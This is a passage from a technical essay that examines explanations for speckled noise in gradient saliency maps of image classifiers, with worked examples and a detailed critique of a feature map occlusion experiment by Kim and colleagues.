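Saturation explains why pixels on the object can be dark, as Kim and colleagues point out, but not why pixels on the grass are bright. At most, it makes existing specks easier to see, because people rescale a map before displaying it. If the gradient is 1.0 on the animal and 0.1 on the grass, the grass looks almost black. If saturation cuts the animal's gradient to 0.1, the two look equally bright, even though the gradient on the grass hasn't changed.

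Saturation therefore implies that the network needs the dark pixels, but it leaves open whether the specks are informative in any of the three senses.

### Pooling and striding

Part of the speckle comes from the way convolutional networks shrink their feature maps. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) analysed attribution maps by spatial frequency. Gradient-based maps had more power at high frequencies, which capture differences between one pixel and the next, than maps from methods that only alter the image and observe the output.

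Max-pooling can make an even gradient map uneven. Suppose a gradient of 1 arrives at every pooled unit. Max-pooling over two-by-two blocks passes each 1 back to a single position and gives the other three 0. Average pooling would give all four positions 0.25 and keep the map even.

Striding, which means moving a filter by more than one position at a time, leaves a similar trace. If a filter three positions wide moves along a row two positions at a time, every second position lies under two placements of the filter and the rest lie under one. If the filter's weights are all 1 and the gradient at every output is 1, the gradients at the input positions are 1, 2, 1, 2 and so on.

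Muzellec and colleagues followed the gradient back through a ResNet-50 and saw the share of high frequencies jump at each max-pooling layer. An untrained ResNet-50 showed a similar trend, so the jumps don't depend on what the network learned. When the researchers replaced max-pooling with average pooling, the high-frequency content differed clearly from the max-pooling network's. VGG-16 gave similar results. This evidence is stronger than the evidence for the fluctuation account, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and the effect changed too.

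They then asked whether the high-frequency part is worth keeping. Near an image, a good gradient should predict how the score responds to a small change $\varepsilon$:

$$S(x + \varepsilon) \approx S(x) + \varepsilon \cdot \nabla S(x).$$

They removed the high frequencies from the gradient and found that the prediction was nearly as accurate as before. The prediction was less accurate when they replaced the gradient with zeros, a shuffled copy of itself or random values. They concluded that the high frequencies are uninformative and can count as noise.

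A defender might reply that this goes too far, because the result depends on which changes one tries. Suppose the gradient along a row of four pixels is $(3, -1, 3, -1)$. Smoothing turns it into $(1, 1, 1, 1)$. If all four pixels brighten by 0.1, both versions predict a rise of 0.4. If the pixels change by $(0.1, -0.1, 0.1, -0.1)$, the original gradient predicts a rise of 0.8 and the smoothed one predicts none. An attacker would pick the second change. High frequencies in the gradient can therefore be useless for predicting the effect of ordinary changes and still account for most of a network's weakness to adversarial ones.

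Filtering also raised the plain saliency map's faithfulness score from 0.18 to 0.28. This score is high if the class probability falls quickly when the brightest pixels are deleted first and rises quickly when they are inserted first. But Muzellec and colleagues had chosen the filter to maximise faithfulness, though on other images. A second measure is the correlation between a map's values and the drop in the class score after removing random sets of pixels. On this measure, the map went from 0.40 to 0.39. They attribute the lack of improvement to a bias in the measure, since random maps score higher on it when they contain more high frequencies. They also acknowledge that the field has no settled metrics, so these scores are weak evidence.

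The pooling experiments show that the exact position of a speck can be an artefact of the network's architecture. If the brightest pixel in a small patch of grass is bright because its value was slightly higher than the others in its pooling block, the network would have done almost as well with the neighbouring pixel. The experiments don't show whether the network relies on the patch itself. Max-pooling also can't explain all of the noise, since Muzellec and colleagues found that filtering helped vision transformers less than convolutional networks and suspect that the transformers' noise has another cause.

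### Random initialisation

Training starts from random weights and presents the images in random order. If repeating the same training produces different noise each time, much of the noise must come from chance.

Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, trained 30 copies of ResNet-18 on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes. The copies were almost equally good, with validation accuracies between 87.4% and 89.1%. For each image, the researchers computed the average $\mu$ of the 30 saliency maps and the standard deviation $\sigma$ at every pixel, and divided the overall size of one by that of the other:

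$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\lVert \mu \rVert_2}{\lVert \sigma \rVert_2}.$$

A ratio below 1 means the maps differ from their average by more than the size of the average. The ratio was below 1 for all three architectures tested, on both Imagenette and CIFAR-10.

| Dataset | VGG-19 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.436 | 0.555 | 0.435 |
| Imagenette | 0.585 | 0.589 | 0.444 |

The average squared size of a single map is $\lVert \mu \rVert^2 + \lVert \sigma \rVert^2$, so with a ratio of 0.59 the part common to all the networks is about $0.59^2/(1 + 0.59^2) \approx 0.26$ of the total. Other networks of the same kind would therefore reproduce roughly a quarter of a ResNet-18 map, measured by squared size. For some images, Woerl and colleagues found almost no overlap between the area one network highlighted and the average map. A shared quarter is compatible with the results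 on adversarial examples, which often fool networks other than the one they were made for.

In a separate comparison, starting all the networks from the same random weights raised the ratio only from 0.694 to 0.830, so the random order of the training images also contributes. Retraining with a slower, more conventional method gave a ratio of 0.79, which suggests that fast training was not the cause.

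Woerl and colleagues also varied the architecture on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. They built networks with one to four convolutional layers and 4 to 128 filters, with and without ReLU and max-pooling, and trained 20 copies of each. The maps became more consistent with more filters and less consistent with more layers, and adding ReLU or max-pooling reduced consistency the most. The kink in ReLU seems not to be the cause. For VGG-19 on Imagenette, they had replaced ReLU with softplus, a similar but smooth function, and the maps still varied about as much from network to network.

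A network can depend on something it acquired by chance, so we can't conclude that three-quarters of each map is meaningless. In the lighting example of the previous section, $x_1 = s + d$ and $x_2 = d$. If we add a third pixel that also records only the interference, $x_3 = d$, one network might learn $x_1 - x_2$ and another $x_1 - x_3$. Both recover $s$ perfectly, and their maps are $(1, -1, 0)$ and $(1, 0, -1)$. Each network uses one of the two grass pixels by chance, but would fail without it.

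Woerl and colleagues write that variability doesn't make the attributions wrong, and they suspect that the networks differ partly because they use different features of the same object. Their warning is for scientists who train a classifier on, say, images of tumours and read its saliency map to learn about tumours. For that purpose the random part is spurious because it isn't a property of the data, though it may still accurately describe the one network that produced the map.

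### Adding the same function to every logit

Another argument requires no experiment. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, observe that one can change a network's saliency maps at will without changing any of its probabilities. Take any function $h(x)$ of the image and add it to the logit of every class:

$$\tilde{S}_c(x) = S_c(x) + h(x).$$

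The softmax function then gives

$$\tilde{p}_c = \frac{e^{S_c + h}}{\sum_j e^{S_j + h}} = \frac{e^h\, e^{S_c}}{e^h \sum_j e^{S_j}} = p_c,$$

because the factor $e^h$ cancels. The network makes the same decisions with the same confidence on every image, and it has the same training loss. But its saliency map has become

$$\tilde{M}_c(x) = M_c(x) + \nabla h(x),$$

and since $h$ is arbitrary, the map can look like anything.

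In the four-pixel network, for example, the image is $x = (0.9,\ 0.5,\ 0.1,\ 0.4)$, with grass on the last two pixels. The cat map is zero everywhere because the only hidden unit that feeds the cat logit is off. The table shows the effect of adding two different functions to both logits.

| Added function $h$ | Logits (dog, cat) | Probability of dog | Dog map | Cat map | Dog map minus cat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
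| none | 3.7, 2.0 | 85% | (0, 3, 6, −1) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 3, 6, −1) |
| $-6x_3 + x_4$ | 3.5, 1.8 | 85% | (0, 3, 0, 0) | (0, 0, −6, 1) | (0, 3, 6, −1) |
| $-5x_3 + 10x_4$ | 7.2, 5.5 | 85% | (0, 3, 1, 9) | (0, 0, −5, 10) | (0, 3, 6, −1) |

All three networks classify every image the same way, but the first function removes all the noise from the dog map, leaving only the dog highlighted. The second moves the brightest speck from one grass pixel to the other.

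The last column never changes because, as the previous section noted, anything that all logits share drops out of the gradient of the margin between the correct class $c$ and the runner-up $r$:

$$\nabla(\tilde{S}_c - \tilde{S}_r) = (M_c + \nabla h) - (M_r + \nabla h) = M_c - M_r.$$

The gradient of a class's probability is immune for the same reason. Woerl and colleagues derive it as

$$\nabla p_c = p_c \Big( M_c - \sum_j p_j M_j \Big),$$

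in which a common $\nabla h$ cancels because the probabilities add up to 1. They avoid using it, though, because it shrinks to zero when the network is nearly certain.

*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) modifies a VGG-19 without changing the probabilities it outputs. In the modified network, logit-based heatmaps taken at the last convolutional layer highlight the upper left corner whatever the picture shows, while heatmaps based on probabilities are unaffected. This modification was deliberate, but *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) raises the possibility that two ordinary training runs could produce networks with matching probabilities and very different logit gradients.

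The noise may be spurious because training does not directly change the part that all logits share. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the derivative with respect to the logit of class $c$ is the predicted probability $p_c$, minus 1 if $c$ is the correct class. Summed over all classes, this is $1 - 1 = 0$, so the shared part changes only as a side effect of updates to weights in earlier layers, which all the logits depend on.

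Still, the argument shows only what logit maps could contain. Srinivas and Fleuret find it puzzling that the maps of ordinary networks are as orderly as they are. They treat a logit as the logarithm of a probability density, up to a constant, so that its gradient shows which changes would make the picture more typical of its class. They hypothesise that maps look sensible to the extent that this implicit model of images resembles real images. Training an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 to improve the resemblance made its gradients more structured, but its accuracy fell from 78.01% to 72.20%. Reducing the resemblance made the gradients less structured. On this view, a speck on the grass may reflect what photographs usually look like and have no bearing on the choice between dog and cat.

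According to the softmax argument, a logit map, clean or noisy, isn't evidence that the network relies on the pixels it highlights. The argument can't establish that the noise is spurious, because noise may remain in the margin's gradient, as the bright grass pixel does in the table. The same problem affects experiments that delete pixels and record the change in a logit, and Srinivas and Fleuret recommend recording probabilities or accuracy instead.

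### Background activations that pass the ReLU gates

Kim and colleagues thought these theories lacked sufficient evidence, and they looked for the cause inside the network. They define noise as gradient on the background. Gradient can reach a background pixel only through a path of open gates from the logit, so some units between the two must have positive pre-activations. They hypothesise that background features irrelevant to the decision still produce positive pre-activations, which pass through ReLU in the forward pass and let gradient through in the backward pass.

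They had expected a trained network to filter out most of the background layer by layer. To check, they displayed the feature maps of their CIFAR-10 network for several images with noisy saliency maps, and found substantial background activations in every convolutional layer. The fully connected layers take the whole last convolutional layer as input, so most of its activations receive some gradient, including those on the background, and the open gates pass that gradient back to the pixels.

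The pictures are persuasive but limited evidence. Kim and colleagues describe the amount of background activation only as "significant". They don't report separate counts for background and object, or compare images with noisy maps to images with cleaner ones. If open gates on the background cause the noise, images or networks with fewer such gates should have cleaner maps. Networks trained to resist adversarial attacks would be a good test, since their maps are known to be cleaner.

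The first half of the hypothesis is also close to a restatement of the chain rule, and Kim and colleagues say that, seen this way, the answer to why maps are noisy is trivial. An open gate explains why a gradient isn't zero, but not why it is large or why it differs from one pixel to the next. A linear network behaves as if every gate were open for every pixel of every image. Its map is therefore a fixed set of weights, and the map is smooth if those weights vary smoothly across the image.

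Closing gates can even make a map noisier. Suppose a grass pixel feeds four hidden units, and the gradients that come back through them are 1.0, −0.9, 1.1 and −1.2. With all four gates open the pixel's gradient is 0 and it is black in the map. If the fourth gate closes, the gradient becomes 1.2. What matters is which gates are open and how the contributions through them add up. The FashionMNIST experiments of Woerl and colleagues point the same way, because their networks without ReLU, which block nothing, had more consistent maps than those with it. (Their ratio measures agreement between networks, though, and not how speckled a map looks.)

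Another gap is that gradient can reach the grass through units centred on the dog, because units in later layers cover large areas of the picture. The first layer of the CIFAR-10 network has three-by-three filters. If the other three convolutional layers have them too, a unit in the last of these layers covers a square of 14 by 14 pixels, almost a fifth of the picture. A unit centred on the dog's ear would then cover a lot of grass as well. So a bright background pixel doesn't imply an active background unit in every layer.

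### Growth from layer to layer

Kim and colleagues also argue that the noise is so strong because repeated multiplication makes it grow exponentially as the gradient travels back through the network. They compared gradients at successive layers of Inception V4, a much deeper network trained on ImageNet, for images including a photograph of a lighter against a uniform background. Irrelevant regions had relatively small gradients near the output, but became brighter closer to the input, until the map of the pixels was full of scatter. The background stayed dark when they used Rectified Gradient, their modified method, which blocks the gradient at units with low importance scores in every layer.

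Repeated multiplication can inflate a gradient. If each of 20 layers enlarges it by a factor of 1.2, the total factor is $1.2^{20} \approx 38$. But the gradient on the lighter passes through the same layers, so the background gradient can catch up only if it grows faster. If the factor per layer were 1.3 for the background and 1.2 for the lighter, a background gradient that started at a tenth of the lighter's would reach about half of it after 20 layers, since $(1.3/1.2)^{20} \approx 5$. Kim and colleagues don't say why the background should have the larger factor.

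The way they made the pictures may also contribute. Each picture shows the average over all the channels (feature maps) of a layer. If a gradient's sign varies randomly from channel to channel, averaging signed values over $n$ channels shrinks it by a factor of about $\sqrt{n}$, which is 32 for a layer with 1,024 channels but only 1.7 for the three colour channels of the image. An equally erratic gradient would then look about 18 times stronger at the pixels than in the deep layer, even if it had not grown. Plotting the average absolute value, separately for object and background, would show whether the noise accumulates.

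The fluctuation, pooling and chance hypotheses describe how the gradient behaves, and one can confirm them without learning whether the network needs the grass. Kim and colleagues also claim that the activations through which the gradient reaches the background are "irrelevant", meaning that they have little influence on the decision. Neither the feature-map pictures nor the chain rule can support this claim. Testing it requires an intervention, so they occluded those activations and checked whether the margin stayed positive.

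## The feature map occlusion experiment

In the first version of their paper, from February 2019, Kim and colleagues asked whether the background activations that the noise points to have a nontrivial influence on the decision. If they do, a bright speck on the grass comes from activations the network needs. If the network would make the same decision without them, the speck shows only that some gradient passed through a chain of open gates.

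By then, other researchers had designed several attribution methods to clean up saliency maps, assuming that unstable gradients or saturation cause the noise. Kim and colleagues objected that without knowing the cause, researchers must rely on guesswork to design a better method.

They called their own test feature map occlusion. It replaces activations inside a trained network and measures how the margin changes, so it tests how much the network relies on those activations rather than local sensitivity.

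### Occluding activations instead of pixels

Most occlusion experiments cover part of the image. The supplementary materials for *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes* describe a typical set-up for GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier. A 35 by 35 pixel square, filled with the mean pixel value, moves across the image in steps of eight pixels, and the changes in the output form a heatmap. Kim and colleagues contrast their test with Sensitivity, an existing measure that also occludes pixels.

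Pixel occlusion changes the network's input, so every layer processes the occluded image. Feature map occlusion leaves the image intact and alters the activations at some layer, so only the layers after it process altered activations.

A row of six pixels illustrates the difference. The first three lie on a dog and have the value 0.9, and the other three lie on grass and have the value 0.3. A filter subtracts from each pixel the one to its right, and ReLU sets negative results to zero. The last pixel has no right-hand neighbour, so it gets no activation. The only positive activation is $0.9 - 0.3 = 0.6$ at the third pixel, on the dog's outline.

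| Intervention | Activation at the dog's outline |
|---|---|
| none | 0.6 |
| grass pixels set to 0 | 0.9 |
| grass pixels set to 0.9 | 0 |
| grass activations set to 0 | 0.6 |

Covering the grass with black strengthens the dog's outline, and covering it with the dog's own brightness erases the outline, even though the dog's pixels don't change. If the margin falls when the grass is covered, an experimenter can't tell whether the missing grass or the changed outline caused it. Occluding the grass's activations instead of its pixels leaves the outline at 0.6. Artificial edges can still arise in later layers, because a filter there may cover both intact object activations and occluded background ones.

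The activation of 0.6 is the difference between the dog and the grass, so the grass pixels still affect the result even after occluding every grass activation. This matters more in deeper layers, where each unit covers a larger area of the picture. An activation in the middle of the dog may depend on a lot of grass there, and an activation on the grass may depend on the dog.

Pixel occlusion therefore tests whether the decision depends on the background of the photograph, while feature map occlusion tests whether it depends on the network's activations at background positions. The second test suits Kim and colleagues' hypothesis that the noise comes from irrelevant activations that pass the ReLU gates.

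Replacing a value with zero also means something different in the two tests. Kim and colleagues rescaled pixel values to run from −1 to 1, so a zero pixel is medium grey. A zero activation means that a filter did not respond at that position, which is common in a ReLU network. Zero is therefore less unusual for a single activation than for a single pixel, though a whole region of zeros may still be unlike any input the later layers received during training.

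Elsewhere in the paper, Kim and colleagues decided against comparing attribution methods with Sensitivity, which involves no retraining. Performance may drop because the replacement value can make the picture unlike any training image, and not because important pixels were lost. They removed pixels and retrained the network instead. The same objection applies to feature map occlusion, which also involves no retraining, but they don't discuss it when they describe that experiment.

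### The procedure

The network is the small CIFAR-10 classifier described in the first section. All its convolutional filters are three by three, and Kim and colleagues trained it in 20 passes through the data. The experiment goes as follows:

1. Choose ten correctly classified images from each of the ten classes, 100 in total, and make a segmentation mask for each that separates the object from the background.
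2. Run an image through the network up to an intermediate layer.
3. Use the mask to sort that layer's activations into object and background activations.
4. Put the background activations in a random order.
5. Occlude them step by step in that order. After each step, run the remaining layers and record the margin.
6. Repeat with new random orders until there are 50, do the same for all 100 images, and average the margins at each step.
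7. Carry out the procedure at the other layers under study.
8. For comparison, occlude object activations in the same way. (This step belongs to the version of September 2019.)

If $m_i^{(r)}(k)$ is the margin of image $i$ after $k$ steps in the $r$-th random order, the plotted value is

$$\bar m(k) = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100}\ \frac{1}{50}\sum_{r=1}^{50} m_i^{(r)}(k),$$

so each point on a curve is the average of 5,000 margins.

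The network classifies all 100 images correctly before occlusion, so every margin starts above zero. The runner-up class may change during occlusion. If "deer" replaces "cat" as the runner-up, the margin is then measured against "deer", so a positive margin always means that the correct class scores higher than all nine others.

Occluding the background at one layer removes what that layer has computed about it, but later layers still produce activations there. A filter adds a constant to its weighted sum, so if all the activations beneath it are zero and the constant is 0.2, its output is still 0.2. Filters near the object also take in object activations, which then affect the outputs at background positions.

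The mask alone determines which activations count as background. The experiment doesn't use the saliency map, so it treats all background activations the same way, whether or not a bright speck in the map can be traced back to them.

### A margin calculation by hand

Suppose a layer has only four activations, two on the object and two on the background, and feeds two logits directly. The object activations are $(1, 1)$ and the background activations are $(2, 1)$. With the object activations first, the logits are

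$$S_{dog} = 4a_1 + 3a_2 + 1.5a_3 + 0.5a_4, \qquad S_{cat} = a_1 + a_2 + a_3 + a_4.$$

Subtracting the second from the first gives the margin:

$$m = 3a_1 + 2a_2 + 0.5a_3 - 0.5a_4 = 3 + 2 + 1 - 0.5 = 5.5.$$

The margin weights are thus $(3, 2)$ for the object and $(0.5, -0.5)$ for the background. Both background weights are nonzero, so some gradient passes through both background activations towards the pixels.

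The table shows what happens when an experimenter sets either group to zero.

| Occluded | Dog logit | Cat logit | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 10.5 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| background | 7.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| object | 3.5 | 3.0 | 0.5 |

Without the background, the dog logit falls by a third, but the cat logit falls almost as far, so the margin between them drops only from 5.5 to 5.0. Looking at the dog logit alone could therefore make the background seem more important to the decision than it is. Kim and colleagues avoided this error by tracking the margin instead of the logit. The margin also avoids the problem that Srinivas and Fleuret described, in which adding the same function to every logit changes the saliency map but not the decision.

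The intermediate steps are harder to interpret, because the result depends on which background activation goes first.

| Background activations occluded | First activation goes first | Second activation goes first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 6.0 | 5.25 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Removing the first activation lowers the margin by 1.0, and removing the second raises it by 0.5. The average margin after one step is 5.25, a decline of 0.25 that hides both effects.

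The margin after one step could vary far more between random orders without changing the averaged curve. If the background weights were $(5, -9.5)$, the two activations would contribute 10 and −9.5 to the margin. Their sum is still 0.5, so the margin would still start at 5.5 and end at 5.0. After one step, it would be −4.5 in half of the orders, where the network wrongly answers "cat", and 15 in the other half. The average of those two values is still 5.25.

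This holds for any number of activations if the margin is a weighted sum of them and occlusion sets them to zero. After $k$ of $n$ activations have gone in random order, each one has disappeared with probability $k/n$, so the expected margin is

$$\mathbb{E}[m(k)] = m(0) - \frac{k}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i a_i.$$

This is a straight line from the starting margin to the final one, so the intermediate points add no information beyond the two endpoints, however many orders the experimenter averages over.

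In the CIFAR-10 network, ReLU units lie between every convolutional layer and the logits, so the curve can bend, and its shape is informative. The gazelle detector from the previous section keeps its full score as long as one horn is visible. Occluding its two horn activations in random order leaves the score at 1 after the first step and reduces it to 0 after the second. A curve that starts flat and then falls therefore suggests that activations can substitute for one another. If a unit needed both horns, the score would drop to 0 at the first step. A curve that falls steeply and then levels off therefore suggests that activations work only in combination.

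Occluding the object in the four-activation example reduces the margin to 2.5 or 3.5 after one step (3.0 on average) and to 0.5 at the end. The margin is still positive without any object activations, so the network would still answer "dog". If activations were considered unimportant whenever the margin stays positive without them, both the object and the background would be unimportant. Both curves are needed to show that the object accounts for 5.0 of the margin and the background for 0.5.

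### Two versions of the result

In the February version, Kim and colleagues occluded the background activations and found that the average margin stayed positive, meaning that the network still favoured the correct class on average. They concluded that those activations, and the specks they produce in saliency maps, were not essential to the decision, and they took this to refute the view that the noise is informative.

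The September 2019 version, which they presented at a workshop at the computer vision conference ICCV, also occludes object activations for comparison. This affected the final decision more than occluding background activations did. From this they infer that object features are "much more relevant to the model decision than background features". This conclusion is weaker than the earlier one, since background features can matter much less than object features and still matter.

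Kim and colleagues present the September result as two plots, with no numbers in the text. They don't give the average margin before occlusion, after occluding the whole background, or after occluding the whole object, so they don't state how large a difference "much more relevant" describes. The margin would stay positive whether it fell from 10 to 9 or from 10 to 1, but the second fall would mean that the background supplied most of the network's lead over the runner-up.

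The experiment also serves a different purpose in the September version. Kim and colleagues still argue that saliency maps can be untruthful, but they base this on training dataset occlusion, in which they trained a network on images with a meaningless patch in one corner. They add that the patch experiment doesn't imply that all noise corresponds to irrelevant features.

Feature map occlusion supports their account of where the noise comes from. They combine this result with their pictures of feature maps, in which the network seemed to keep background features about as readily as object features. If the object matters far more to the decision but the network keeps both alike, then it doesn't filter features by relevance in the forward pass. Rectified Gradient, their modified saliency method, is meant to do this filtering in the backward pass.

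The occlusion result supports the first half of that argument much better than the pictures support the second half. Kim and colleagues themselves call the pictures qualitative. The argument also moves from "less relevant" to "irrelevant". The occlusion experiment only compares the relevance of the two groups, but the hypothesis about noise concerns features that the network could do without.

### Details missing from the paper

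Anyone repeating the experiment has to guess several settings, most importantly the value that replaces an occluded activation. Kim and colleagues write that they "occluded" activations, which may mean setting them to zero, to a mean or to something else. If they used zero, many of the steps may not have changed the margin, because they suppose, in discussing another experiment, that most activations in a ReLU network are already zero. By contrast, the supplementary materials for *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes* specify the replacement value, patch size and step length in a single sentence.

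The paper also doesn't explain how a mask drawn on the image is applied to the smaller feature maps. A CIFAR-10 image is 32 pixels wide. If the convolutions preserve the size of their input, the feature maps after the first pooling layer are 16 positions wide, and each position corresponds to a block of two by two pixels. Blocks on the object's outline can contain both object and background pixels. Suppose the object is a square that runs from the 6th through the 18th pixel in each direction. Counting only the blocks wholly inside the mask gives 6 by 6, or 36, object positions, while counting every block that touches the mask gives 7 by 7, or 49.

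The 13 disputed positions lie along the object's outline, where many filters respond to its shape. The strict rule counts them as background, so occluding the background would also remove part of the evidence for the object's shape and make the background seem more important than it is. The generous rule counts them as part of the object, which then includes some of the adjacent background.

The unit of occlusion is also unclear. In a layer with 64 filters, each position has 64 activations, and an experimenter can occlude them one by one or all at once. This choice can matter a lot. Suppose, for example, that two filters, one for eyes and one for fur, are both active with value 1 at two positions. A unit in the next layer computes $\max(0,\ eye + fur - 1)$ at each position, so it is positive only when both filters are active there. A max-pooling layer then keeps the larger of the two results,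 so the pooled output is 1.

Removing one whole position leaves the other intact, so the output is still 1 at the halfway point. If the experimenter instead removes two of the four activations at random, only two of the six possible pairs leave a complete position. The other four reduce the output to 0, so the average output is $2/6 \approx 0.33$. Both methods give an output of 0 once everything is occluded, so the choice between them only affects the shape of the curve before that point.

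In the text, Kim and colleagues don't name the "intermediate layers" they occluded or state whether they occluded one layer at a time. They required the ten images per class to be correctly classified, but don't explain how else they selected them or whether the images came from the training or the test data.

They also report no spread across images. Averaging over 100 photographs can hide failures in the same way as averaging over orders. If occlusion left 90 images with a margin of 6 and ten with a margin of −1, the average would still be 5.3, although the network would misclassify a tenth of the images. The share of images that keep their label would have shown whether this happened, and the experimenters could have calculated it from the margins they already had.

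The README in the code repository for *Rectified Gradient* doesn't include the missing settings. In it, Kim and colleagues describe the contents as experiment code and link to attribution maps for 1,500 randomly chosen ImageNet images, but they don't describe feature map occlusion or mention the 100 segmentation masks. The ImageNet maps don't help here because they show what different attribution methods highlight, not how occluding activations affects a decision.

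No replication of the experiment appears to have been published, either on CIFAR-10 or with a larger network. Repeating it would take little computation, because the network is tiny and each measurement only requires running its remaining layers. Making the masks would take more work, because CIFAR-10 has class labels but no object outlines. So far, the finding that object activations matter more than background activations comes from one small network and 100 images.

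## What the occlusion result shows and what it does not

Even if larger networks also kept a positive margin without the background activations, and removing the object activations did more damage, it wouldn't follow that the noise in saliency maps is spurious. That conclusion needs several further assumptions, some of which Kim and colleagues could have checked with the margins they had already computed.

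### Small effects and large gradients

Let $m$ be the margin, $a_i$ an activation at the occluded layer and $R_i = \partial m / \partial a_i$ the gradient that reaches it. Setting the activation to zero moves it by $-a_i$, so the margin changes by about

$$\Delta m \approx -a_i R_i.$$

This is exact if no later gate opens or closes and no pooling block selects a different input as the activation goes from $a_i$ to 0. Otherwise, the average gradient between 0 and $a_i$ has to replace $R_i$.

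The map of the margin at pixel $j$ is

$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial x_j} = \sum_i \mathbb{1}[z_i > 0]\; R_i\; \frac{\partial z_i}{\partial x_j}.$$

This formula depends only on whether the gate is open, not on the size of the activation. The usual map of a single logit has the same form, with the logit's gradient in place of the margin's. Now take two units, each connected to its own pixel with a weight of 1.

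| Activation $a$ | Gradient $R$ | Drop in margin when $a$ is set to zero | Value in the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5 | 0.05 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The first pixel is five times as bright as the second in the saliency map, but occluding the second unit lowers the margin forty times as much as occluding the first. Both numbers are correct. Brightening the first pixel in the photograph by 0.1 adds 0.5 to the margin, while the same change to the second adds only 0.1. Occluding the first unit removes little because the unit is barely above its threshold in this photograph.

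If background activations were weak but had large gradients, the saliency map would be noisy and the occlusion curve would still be flat. The experiment measures how much the network relies on these activations, so it can't refute the claim that the network is locally sensitive to the scattered pixels.

Kim and colleagues use the same distinction to justify Rectified Gradient. Its importance score for a unit is $a_i R_i$, which they describe as approximately the unit's contribution to the output. They rejected selecting units by gradient alone. In their four-input example from the first section, that method would have picked the input that contributes nothing.

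This gap is a serious problem for anyone who concludes that the gradient is wrong, but not for a reader who wants to know what the decision relied on. Reporting the sum of $a_i R_i$ over the background alongside the sum of $|R_i|$ would show whether weak activations explain the result.

Small effects can also add up. A thousand background activations like the first one in the table would contribute 50 to the margin if all their gradients had the same sign. With random signs, the total would typically be about $0.05 \times \sqrt{1000} \approx 1.6$. Occluding the whole background measures only their total effect, so a small drop doesn't mean each activation was unimportant.

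### Necessary and sufficient evidence

Suppose that the object and the background each provide evidence for the correct class, $o$ and $b$, and that the network needs only one of them, as the gazelle detector needed only one horn:

$$m = 4\min(1,\ o + b), \qquad o = b = 1.$$

The margin is 4, and it stays at 4 when either the background or the object is occluded, but it falls to 0 when both are. An experimenter who occludes only the background would conclude that the network doesn't use it, and one who occludes only the object could conclude the same about the object.

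Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, calls this overdetermination and argues that intervening on one component at a time systematically misses causes when any one of several would be enough to produce the effect.

This example has a weakness as a defence of the noise, because the score is saturated, as with the two horns, so the background would be dark in the map. Redundant evidence can be bright if the network takes a maximum instead, as max-pooling does. With $m = 4\max(o, b)$, $o = 1$ and $b = 1.01$, the background receives the whole gradient and supplies the entire margin of 4.04 in the unaltered image. Removing the background reduces the margin only to 4, because the maximum then comes from the object.

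A feature is necessary if the network can't reach its decision without it, and sufficient if the network can reach that decision from the feature alone. Neither property implies the other, and Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain how to test them separately. Activation patching replaces activations in one run of a network with activations saved from a run on another input. Putting activations from an altered input into a normal run shows which ones are necessary. Putting normal activations into a run on the altered input shows which ones are sufficient to restore the behaviour.

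Their example uses logic gates. If either of two components is enough (an OR gate), breaking one has no effect, but restoring one is sufficient. If both are needed (an AND gate), breaking either has an effect, but restoring only one does nothing. Occluding the background tests only the effect of breaking a component, so it would miss a background that could support the decision without the object.

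Object occlusion partly fills this gap. Every activation in a convolutional layer counts as either object or background, so removing all object activations leaves only the background. The same run therefore tests both whether the object is necessary and whether the background is sufficient. Each image has four possible results across the two runs.

| Class without the background | Class without the object | Interpretation |
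|---|---|---|
| correct | correct | either group is sufficient |
| correct | wrong | the object is necessary and sufficient |
| wrong | correct | the background is necessary and sufficient |
| wrong | wrong | the network needs both |

Kim and colleagues had the data to sort their 100 images into these rows, but they reported averages and a comparison between the two groups. Images in the second row would best support their view. Images in the first row would be compatible with the network relying heavily on the background when the object is unclear.

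*Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) proposes measuring how necessary a feature is by changing only that feature and counting how often the output changes. To measure how sufficient it is, the paper fixes the feature, varies everything else and counts how often the output stays the same. Computed for the background, these two frequencies would be easier to interpret than an average margin.

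Occluding both groups in a fourth run would reveal the redundancy in the first example. The background adds nothing when the object is present, but it adds 4 when the object is absent. The average of these two effects, 2, is the background's Shapley value. Shapley values are a standard way of dividing credit among features that work together, and the object's value is also 2. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) cites earlier work that interprets each term of a Shapley value as the feature's sufficiency in combination with a particular set of other features.

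The fourth run also serves as a baseline. If occlusion sets a whole layer to zero, the later layers receive the same input for every photograph and always output the same label, say "ship". The ten ship images in the sample would then keep their label, so for those images, keeping the label when only the background is occluded is weak evidence that the object activations determined it.

*On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (2026) defines a general version of this weak standard. An explanation of one input's class is deletion sufficient if the class stays the same however much of the rest of the input is deleted. The condition guarantees nothing about other inputs, and uninformative explanations can meet it. For example, deleting parts of a network diagram that has no closed loops can never create one, so any single node is a deletion sufficient explanation for "has no loops". Background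 occlusion nearly tests this condition for the object activations, but it uses only 50 random deletion orders per image.

Redundancy can also exist within a group or arise later in the network. Heimersheim and Nanda describe language models in which backup components become active after researchers disable the usual ones. In one case the backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, a background contribution of 3 would be measured as 0.9. Nobody appears to have looked for backups in the small CIFAR-10 network, so this objection is possible but has no direct evidence, whereas the fourth run is definitely missing.

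### Receptive fields

The segmentation mask divides activations by their position, but an activation's position doesn't fully determine what it responds to. The area of the image that can affect a unit is its receptive field, and it grows from layer to layer. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) gives its width for a chain of $L$ layers as

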